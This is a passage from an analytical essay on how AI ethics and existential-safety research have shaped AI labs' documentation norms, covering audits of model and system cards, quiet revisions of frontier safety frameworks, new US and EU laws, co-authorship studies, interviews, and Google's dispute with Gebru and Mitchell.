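The differences between companies only loosely follow the divide between the two research communities. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, well ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. Low scores on social impacts were not limited to labs with many safety researchers. Mistral, a French company with few ties to the existential-safety community, averaged 0.32, and xAI scored zero on every topic.

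Anthropic also scored zero on labor for all nine of its releases. The scoring guide gives no credit for generic references, so a general promise of fair pay, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system card, would probably still score zero.

### The decline, and a late recovery

Average scores fell for several years. These are the figures for five of the quarters in the audit.

| Quarter | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | All seven topics |
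|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Some of the fall could reflect a change in who was releasing models. Only a few organizations did so in 2022, and many of them documented their work carefully, while the later quarters include dozens of newcomers. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the audit. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These companies had shown they could produce the information, so lack of expertise cannot fully explain the decline.

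In the third quarter of 2025, bias reporting returned to about its 2023 level, and reporting on sensitive content recovered even more strongly. Environmental reporting kept falling. The recovery is based on 11 releases, and the search for reports ended that October, so it may have been a temporary fluctuation. If it was genuine, its speed would also suggest that developers had been choosing to leave the material out.

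In the autumn of 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people, showing them the trends and asking for explanations. One employee of a for-profit company said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. A university researcher gave a similar reason for why reporting on sensitive content had fared relatively well. Toxic output embarrasses a company, the researcher said, so corporate risk management already covers it, whereas unequal performance is less likely to cause a scandal.

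Some explanations were more innocent. Several interviewees said that good tests for most of these topics don't exist, and one at a nonprofit mentioned a shortage of research staff. But the most revealing answer may have come from the employee who said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

In the published answers, no interviewee blames work on catastrophic risk for taking staff or space away from work on bias. This is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, since the interviewers asked about barriers in general, not about competition between the two kinds of testing. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. The interviewees' explanations are plausible and fit the pattern of scores, but ten interviews are too few to show how common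 each motive is.

### Model cards with nothing in them

The contrast between how widely developers use model cards and what the cards contain is sharpest on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues had collected there up to October 2022 with the 461,181 on the site in July 2024. The share of models with a card rose from 43 to 60 percent, while the share of cards with a section on risks or limitations fell from 17 to 14 percent.

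The share of all cards with actual information on risk fell much more, from between 13 and 16 percent in 2022 (the paper gives two inconsistent totals for that year) to about 2 percent in 2024. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section in 2024, 52,983 still had the template's default text, which asks the developer to fill in the details, and only 9,668 contained any actual information. Most of the sections were also copies of one another. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who adapt an existing model often reuse its card.

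Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card so that developers would think about whom their model might fail. A website can spread the form by supplying the headings automatically, but developers can then use it without doing that thinking. The count gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a model with a million downloads, so it probably exaggerates the practical harm. It is still a good reason not to measure the AI ethics community's influence by the number of model cards.

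The cards that do contain something mostly cover subjects that ethics researchers care about. Discrimination and toxic content account for 44 percent of the risks in the catalog, and technical failures for 37 percent. Malicious use makes up about 4 percent, and an AI pursuing its own goals less than 1 percent. These shares are approximate, because Rao and colleagues sorted the risks with a language model whose labels matched human judgment on 84 percent of a sample. Among ordinary developers, concern about catastrophe has hardly replaced the model card's original content, which most cards leave blank.

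Large companies have also become less open by a broader measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so not all of the drop is backsliding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, which the index interprets as a sign that they want to avoid low scores but have little reason to seek high ones. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, so demand from corporate customers may do more for transparency than either research community does.

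### Is reporting on dangerous capabilities any better?

Nobody appears to have scored dangerous-capability evaluations on the same scale, or across a similar number of releases. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system that could cover hundreds of models, but the system scores how complete their documentation is in general.

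The nearest equivalent, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), is much smaller. It proposes a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, on the grounds that no widely used standard existed for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations. It cites Mitchell and colleagues when describing the model reports in which these results appear. Safety researchers were in effect proposing a reporting standard for their own tests, as fairness researchers had done in 2018 for the same kind of document.

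Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They judged each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and let the companies' safety teams comment before settling the grades. For its best-documented test, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. For example, no report included a sample test question or stated what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

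Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which made it look as though the newer model was no better. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers later asked the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The designers published their recommended method after OpenAI's report, so the company had not ignored it. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others.

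On the social-impact audit's scale, many of these reports would probably score a 2, because they give a concrete result but leave out conditions that a reader needs. That score is far above the average for bias in the same year. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, and some other companies had published none for their flagship models. The leading labs probably describe their weapons tests more fully than their bias tests, but it is unknown whether the industry as a whole does.

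Poor reporting also affects tests of ordinary skills such as mathematics and coding, where companies have good reason to advertise their results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined about 100,000 published results for more than 5,800 models and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Developers evidently document most kinds of evaluation poorly, so a missing detail about bias is not in itself a sign that they care less about bias.

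### Safety frameworks that change quietly

For the existential-safety community, the document to watch is the frontier safety framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of these frameworks from twelve developers and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions.

Developers published a changelog or other explanation for eight of the revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 changes that affected what the companies had to do. The developers gave no indication of 118 of these changes (30 percent). For another 134, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but did not make clear how the specific commitment had changed. A reader who relied on the companies' explanations would have missed or misunderstood 64 percent of the changes.

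Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to substantial acceleration from historical rates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling research and access by outsiders and governments. The next version replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

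Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as gains, 249 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them, though a third of the new commitments came from a single revision by Meta. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one, and this difference is harder to dismiss.

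Anthropic's AI model Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Other versions of Claude often disagreed about whether a change counted as fully or only partly announced, so the 64 percent figure is uncertain. They agreed much more often on which changes the companies had not mentioned. One of the companies in the study also made the coder, which is a little awkward, although the results are unfavorable to Anthropic. Its explanation of the 2026 rewrite left 58 of 86 changes unclear or unmentioned.

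### What governments adopted

Governments have adopted practices from both communities, at first through voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made such commitments at the White House. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, much as model cards do, and to cover effects on fairness and bias. They also promised to test for biological and cyber risks before release and to protect unreleased model weights. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 system card four months earlier, so the reporting commitment partly confirmed what the leading companies were already doing.

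Frontier safety frameworks followed a similar route from one research community into law. A few labs already had one by May 2024, when 16 companies promised at the AI summit in Seoul to publish their own. Within about two years, California law required the largest developers to have one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state can seek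 up to $1 million for a violation. The information on uses and restrictions resembles a short model card, but the law does not require developers to publish error rates by group. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of large-scale deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so the definition does not cover discrimination.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, which gives Zhu's findings some legal significance. A developer can reduce its legal obligations by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to list each change, but Zhu suggests that it should, because a developer can explain the purpose of a revision without revealing which commitments it has removed.

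California's other law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day and covers generative AI much more widely. Developers must post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its size, whether it contains personal information, how they cleaned it, and when they collected it. These items closely match those in the 2018 datasheet. The summary must also cover copyright and whether the developer bought or licensed the data, requirements that more likely reflect complaints from authors and artists.

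Companies' early disclosures comply with the law but contain little information. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted summaries. Anthropic's was the most detailed and tried to cover every required item, but none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to help anyone push for changes in how the companies train their models. There has also been a legal challenge, on the grounds that disclosure would show competitors how companies such as xAI develop their models.

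In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the original timetable allowed the European Commission to fine companies from August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with those duties. Its transparency chapter includes a form where developers describe a model's uses and training data, how they looked for bias in that data, and how much energy the model consumed. The form is closer to what ethics researchers wanted than anything in SB 53. But developers give most of this information to regulators or to companies that build on the model, and don't have to publish it.

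The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories must maintain a framework, review it at least once a year, and explain how and why they changed it. They must also assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and report to the EU's AI Office. xAI signed this chapter but not the one on transparency, and Meta signed neither. Both must still comply with the Act.

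New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 does, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

| Measure | Resembles earlier ethics practice | Resembles earlier safety practice | Legal force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Reports on limits, uses and bias | Tests for biological and cyber risks | Voluntary |
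| EU Code, transparency | Model cards and datasheets | Little | Voluntary route to binding duties |
| EU Code, safety | Little | Frameworks, risk thresholds | Voluntary route to binding duties |
| SB 53 | Intended uses and restrictions | Frameworks, catastrophic-risk assessments | Binding since January 2026 |
| AB 2013 | Datasheets | None | Took effect in January 2026; challenged |
| RAISE Act | Little | Frameworks, incident reports | From January 2027 |

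The resemblance to datasheets is only weak evidence of influence, because a legislator who wanted to know what was in a training set might have asked many of the same questions without reading Gebru and colleagues. The rules on frontier safety frameworks have fewer possible sources. SB 53 requires the same type of document, under the same name, that the labs were already publishing, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. A company that already has a framework loses little if the law requires its competitors to write one.

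The rules that resemble ethics practice also apply to many more developers than the safety rules do. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's safety chapter cover perhaps a few dozen companies at most, but safety researchers obtained stricter duties for those companies. Counting statutes would therefore be a misleading way to judge which community had more influence.

### Did the labs keep the form and drop the content?

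The evidence partly supports this claim. Leading labs reported less on bias and the environment as their system cards grew longer, and most model cards on Hugging Face do not mention risk. But the timing does not establish that safety content displaced ethics content. Bias reporting recovered in 2025 while the safety chapters were still expanding. Environmental reporting did not recover, but the energy use of data centers is an obvious explanation for its decline.

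Safety researchers have also had trouble keeping their content in documents that companies control. Companies have removed numbers from thresholds and made promised outside access optional. Both communities persuaded companies to publish a particular kind of document, but neither could ensure that companies filled it in properly. The two communities now depend on each other's inventions. For example, in its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon promises to publish the results of its safety and security evaluations in documents such as its service cards, which are its version of the model card.

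Much of the ethics content has moved from developers' reports to outside research. Outsiders have published hundreds of results on bias and unequal performance, usually in more detail than the developers had given. This division of labor is reasonable for problems that researchers can study by querying a model, and it avoids having a company grade itself. It works badly for energy use and training data, where the developer has the facts, although the EU's form now gives regulators a way to ask for them. It works even less well for information about the people who label data and moderate content. The 2018 datasheet included a question about their pay, but outsiders can't learn the answer by testing the model, and none of the measures in the table requires a developer to disclose it.

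## Evidence from co-authorship data and interviews

Published documents seldom record who pushed for a passage or whose research that person had read. Some researchers have tried to study the people involved more directly by counting co-authorships, comparing what the two communities write about, or interviewing staff at technology companies. Their studies help show how far apart the communities are, but the best-known figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

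### How separate are the authors?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main meetings on machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

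Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers together. They then built a co-authorship graph, in which each author is a point and a tie is a line between two people who have written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the graph to 4,564 authors.

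Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In this graph, it is the share of ties that connect two authors from the same community. Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, and so have three ethics researchers. One of the safety researchers has also written with two of the ethics researchers. That makes eight ties, six of them within a community, so homophily is 6/8, or 75 percent. If the six people had chosen co-authors at random, it would have been about 40 percent, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs are within a community.

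Homophily within a single community is usually lower than the overall figure, because a tie between the two communities counts against both of them but only once in the total. In the example, three of the safety researchers' five ties, or 60 percent, are with one another.

Roytburg and Miller report an overall homophily of 83.1 percent, with 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. They describe these ties as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be right, because by their own labels 51 percent of the authors in the graph are mixed. Also, about 17 percent of the ties are between safety and ethics, which would be impossible if each author had written only pure safety papers or only pure ethics papers, since any joint paper would have to be both.

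The three percentages fit together exactly if everyone belongs to one of two groups. For every 100 ties between the communities, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 percent. So the calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to one side. If so, the result means that people who lean toward one field mostly write with others who lean the same way, which is a milder finding than the one Roytburg and Miller announce.

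The method partly produces even this milder finding, because a shared paper counts toward the label of each co-author. Suppose every researcher writes three papers and a coin toss decides the topic of each, so nobody prefers either field. If two researchers share one paper on safety, each is labelled an ethics researcher only if both of their other papers are on ethics, a one in four chance. The two will therefore get the same label 62.5 percent of the time (¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼). If they share two of their three papers, the figure is 75 percent.

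Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the co-authorship ties. Both tests break the connection between an author's label and the papers used to assign it, so neither corrects for this problem. The two communities are probably still more separate than they would be by chance, but the 83 percent figure overstates the difference.

The large mixed group is also hard to interpret. If authors had drawn their papers at random from the collection, about 59 percent of those with two papers would have been mixed, and a higher share of those with three or more. The actual figure of 51 percent is lower, as expected if people specialize, but not by much. Either many researchers work on both subjects or the keywords are too crude to tell the two apart.

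There is good reason to doubt the keyword labels. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The language model was more accurate, matching two human annotators on 91 and 94 percent of a sample, but it only filtered the papers, and the labels still came from the keywords. The safety list includes "explainability", a common subject at FAccT, and words as general as "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "AI governance" and "deepfakes". A fairness researcher who validates a hiring tool could easily be labeled mixed, and a paper on licensing dangerous models could be labeled ethics.

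The safety group is also much broader than the existential-safety community. For example, Roytburg and Miller told the language model to count as safety work a new method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content. Many people work on such methods without being particularly worried about human extinction.

### The authors who connect the communities

According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields, but the underlying results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then calculated how many of these chains passed through the best-connected people. The table compares the real graph with their two randomized versions.

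| Chains that pass through | Real graph | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5 percent are about 230 people, and 88.1 percent of the chains run through them. But the figure is still 86.4 percent after the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled. In a network with a few very well-connected members, most routes pass through those members, just as most trips between small airports go through a large one. The high concentration is therefore mainly a feature of scientific collaboration and provides little evidence about these two communities.

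The same applies to the claim that the connection is fragile. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 1 percent fell to zero, but it also did so in both randomized versions.

Their figures on distance are more informative. Of pairs of safety authors, 23.6 percent are within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. If the labels were assigned at random, 21.5 percent of mixed pairs would be that close, so there is some real separation. However, only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors are within five steps of each other, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a given safety researcher than to another given ethics researcher. The AI ethics community seems to consist of many small groups rather than a single silo.

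These findings cover only conference papers. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints to avoid unreviewed work and double counting, and they acknowledge that they miss journals and company reports. These omissions probably matter more for safety researchers, who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer describes. OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2, which Solaiman, a social-impact researcher, wrote with Brundage, Clark and others, is the kind of collaboration the study was looking for, but it came out a year too early and not at a conference. Datasheets and model cards also date from before 2020, so the graph can't show who was working together when they were proposed.

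### What the two communities write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared texts instead of co-authors, using only titles and abstracts. The 3,550 papers they studied include safety research from labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, some of which a conference-only collection would miss.

Researchers measured how similar the AI ethics and safety fields were in a given year by using a program to convert each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The fields have grown more alike over time. Safety abstracts have moved closer to the average ethics abstract, while ethics abstracts have not moved toward safety in the same way.

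This could mean that safety researchers are taking up ethics researchers' ideas, which would give some support to the complaint about uncited borrowing. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that recent convergence may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. The technology has also changed. A safety researcher who used to study simulated robots and now studies chatbots will naturally write more about users, social harm and misleading text, even without having read any FAccT papers.

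For a more detailed comparison, one of the two researchers sorted every paper by hand into up to three categories of risk and up to three of remedy. The researcher first used only the categories for the paper's own field, then repeated the work with both fields' categories, so that a FAccT paper could also count as work on a safety problem. The table shows some of the concerns the fields share and how their emphasis differs.

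| Shared concern | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Understanding and controlling the model's internal workings |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Unclear training data | Where the data came from, copyright, abusive content | Effects on capabilities, memorization |
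| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse, uncontrolled abilities |

These overlaps make it harder to trace where recent norms came from. If a lab publishes more about its training data in 2026, the idea could have come from either community. Practices that only one field studies are easier to trace. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods for involving affected people in design are almost absent from safety papers, and that monitoring a model's chain of thought is absent from ethics papers. A lab that monitors its models' reasoning very likely got the idea from safety research.

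Only one person sorted the papers, which is an obvious weakness. The annotator sensibly saw them in random order, but without a second reader there is no way to know how often another person would have chosen different categories. The broad categories for ethics risks came from a taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, so company researchers helped define a field that critics often describe as outside the companies.

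The texts could converge even though the authors were separate, because two people can work on the same problem and learn from each other's papers without writing one together. People usually write with colleagues and students, and the two communities have largely had different employers and funders. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one graph, so they can't show whether the authors are staying apart or slowly mixing. They also made a version of the graph that connected papers with an author in common. Homophily was 71.2 percent in that version, compared with 83.1 percent in the first, so the papers were less divided than their authors.

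If the two communities seldom write together, lab employees probably created the practices that combine their ideas. An employee can take a format from a fairness paper and add tests from a safety paper without either group of researchers knowing. Comparing only the two research communities may therefore give lab employees too little credit for system cards.

### What company researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at what company researchers publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability and to assign each to one of eight subjects. They split the credit for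 papers with authors from several institutions, so OpenAI got half the credit for a paper if two of its four authors worked there.

Company research has increasingly concentrated on alignment and model testing, while work on bias has declined. Strauss and colleagues overstate this when they say that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias in generative AI, since labs still ran some bias tests for their system cards, which the study excluded. But the trend matches the decline that Reuel and colleagues found in developers' own reports.

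Company papers are also cited far more often. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI, with about 120,000 citations, while the universities produced 3,578, with about 79,000. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. These counts probably understate OpenAI's influence, because Strauss and colleagues note that their data seems to lack OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

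The method may have made the decline in bias research look larger than it was. It assigned each paper only one subject, so a paper that tests whether a model gives worse medical advice to some groups might count as testing rather than bias. Companies have also become more secretive. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly for competitive reasons, so a shortage of public papers doesn't prove that nobody at these companies was studying bias.

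Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to what they call "x-risk" ideology. They argue that work on alignment and evaluation originated in concern about existential risk. If this is right, the existential-safety community has influenced which problems the labs study far more than the AI ethics community has. The history is reasonable, but the counts can't separate the two causes, because the study's definition of alignment includes making a system functional and helpful. For example, safety researchers had developed much of the technique in OpenAI's paper on following instructions, but it also made the product much easier to sell, so a company with no interest in existential risk would have wanted it too.

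Universities as well as companies have neglected research on how people actually use AI. Just 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame the universities' low share partly on access, since only the companies can see how people use their products.

They also noticed surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, although experts constantly move between the two. Those moves may matter more for lab norms than joint papers do. A fairness researcher who joins a company and rewrites its review procedure has a large influence, but a co-authorship graph might show only that she stopped publishing.

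### Interviews with the people who do the work

The most useful early interview study is *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019). The researchers interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees without supervisory roles. The researchers also drew on their fieldwork, which included attending meetings of people in these jobs.

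Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a primary reason their jobs existed. Metcalf and colleagues trace that pressure to public crises, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, racial bias in face recognition and pre-trial risk scores, and tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. They say journalists, scholars and concerned employees brought these problems to light. This is fairly direct evidence that work by the AI ethics community, among others, led companies to create ethics jobs. None of the crises they list involved losing control of an advanced AI.

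But the study was not designed to look for the existential-safety community's influence. The researchers chose people who worked on ethics, and OpenAI was much too small in 2019 to qualify. The interviewees may also not have known exactly why their jobs existed, since many companies decide to create a position before hiring anyone for it.

The interviews show why outside criticism often changed form once it reached a company. Managers worried about growth and competitors, so ethics staff had to present their work as better engineering or protection from risk. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Metcalf and colleagues found that staff wanted checklists and toolkits, which suited engineers used to solving technical problems. The danger is that a team completes the checklist and considers ethics done, much as many developers on Hugging Face later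 published model cards without filling them in.

Metcalf and colleagues also describe how companies imitate one another. After a public scandal, competitors adopt similar measures to avoid that particular mistake, so they often end up with the same blind spots. They learn less from each other's good decisions because companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. The known cases of withheld models are therefore probably incomplete and skewed toward companies that wanted publicity. Imitation also means that a company may adopt a norm just because a competitor has, even if no ethics or safety researcher persuaded anyone there.

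*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, describes technology companies whose policies, practices and results have little to do with one another. The companies put products and performance measures first, and the workers had to rely on personal influence because they lacked formal authority. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs", people who push for change throughout a company without much institutional support. They often took considerable personal risks, which may be especially severe for people from marginalized backgrounds. Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell fits this description.

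If norms depend on people like these, the official record understates their role, because an executive announces the policy and the employee who spent two years arguing for it may have left by then. The study is also a reason to be careful with the written procedures that Google, Microsoft and other companies publish, since having a policy is weak evidence that anyone follows it.

For the existential-safety community, the closest counterpart is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture consists of the habits and institutions through which a community produces and spreads what it considers knowledge. The study traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and it treats career advising as one way these ideas spread. Advising could matter for lab norms because an adviser who persuades a young researcher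 to join a lab may affect its practices more than a published paper does. The study deliberately leaves parallel communities mostly aside, including those that study present harms. It can describe a route into the labs, but it doesn't show what people did once they arrived or whether ethics researchers had an equally good route.

The interviews cover different people and different questions. Those with ethics staff are mostly about obstacles inside companies, while the work on safety culture is mostly about how a field grew. Reuel and colleagues' interviews are about reporting on social impacts. No interviewer in these studies asked an ethics researcher and a safety researcher at the same lab for separate accounts of the same decision.

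### Why none of this measures who caused a norm

OpenAI's citation of Mitchell and colleagues in the GPT-4 system card shows how much these methods can miss. A co-authorship graph would not show it, because OpenAI didn't need to write a paper with Mitchell to use her idea. A comparison of abstracts might detect shared vocabulary but not who had read whom. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Metcalf and colleagues did their interviews four years before the GPT-4 card appeared.

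All of these results are imperfect measures of credit. Homophily can be high even if one community greatly influences the other through reading and hiring, and low even if neither has changed anything a company does. Counts of research topics show what employees publish, but a lab can publish hundreds of alignment papers without adopting a rule that would ever delay a product. Interviews come closest because people can explain their reasons, though they may exaggerate their own part or forget where an idea came from.

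A better study would begin with a particular decision, such as a company's first system card or its first threshold for withholding a model. The researchers would interview everyone who drafted, approved or opposed it. They would ask what each person had read and whom they had consulted, and only then mention possible sources. They would check the answers against dated drafts and messages. To judge what would have happened otherwise, they would also compare the company with similar ones that never adopted the practice, or that adopted it without the involvement of one of the two communities. The early datasheet trials at Microsoft and IBM would be a good place to start, since many of the people involved could presumably still be interviewed.

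## Public disputes and joint efforts

People who argue in public usually have to say what they want a company to do, so the disputes provide some evidence that co-authorship data and interviews leave out. This evidence is uneven because people also have a reason to exaggerate their differences when they quarrel. The two communities have fought mostly over which harms deserve attention and money, and less over what a lab should do before and after it releases a model.

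### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, worked on a paper about large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They called it *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* because, they argued, such a model strings words together according to how words usually combine, without any reference to meaning. They made four main complaints:

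- Training the models uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit.
- Text from the web overrepresents the people who post most, and the datasets are too large for anyone to document.
- The race for higher benchmark scores draws researchers away from other approaches to language.
- Readers assume that fluent text has a mind behind it, so the models can mislead them.

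Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers weigh these costs before building a model and collect only as much data as they could afford to document. The second recommendation follows directly from the datasheet, and it would have ruled out most later language models.

Gebru and Google disagree about what happened next. By her account, the company approved the paper in October, and in November a manager told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She said she would do so if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected and why, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, though she says she never resigned. Google also cited an email in which she had criticized its diversity efforts to an internal group.

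Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff that he later published. He wrote that the team had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper fell below Google's standard because it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Dean had a point about energy. The paper repeated an outside estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide. In April 2021, Google researchers including Dean calculated that the figure for that work was about 3.2 tons. But this correction came out after the dispute, and an inflated estimate justifies revising a paper rather than removing its authors' names. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that Google's reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature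 review. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021.

By then Google had also fired Mitchell. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to news reports, which don't contradict the company's account, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The dispute changed Google's procedures somewhat. Sundar Pichai apologized that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, and Google promised new rules for sensitive departures, but it did not assign the review of critical papers to anyone independent. That December, news outlets reported that Google had introduced an additional check on papers about "sensitive topics" earlier in the year and had asked researchers at least once to take a more positive tone.

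Publication review is an awkward issue for safety researchers who want labs to hold back dangerous findings, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-2. A review that can block a recipe for a weapon can also block a paper that embarrasses the company, especially if the same managers decide both cases and don't have to explain their decisions.

It is hard to establish how safety researchers responded at the time. Thousands of academics and Google employees signed a petition supporting Gebru, but safety organizations don't seem to have issued a joint statement. The best evidence that safety researchers came to share her concern is *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. It asked companies to allow criticism and not to retaliate against people who raised concerns. Shortly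 before leaving Google, Gebru had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on similar protection for AI ethics researchers.

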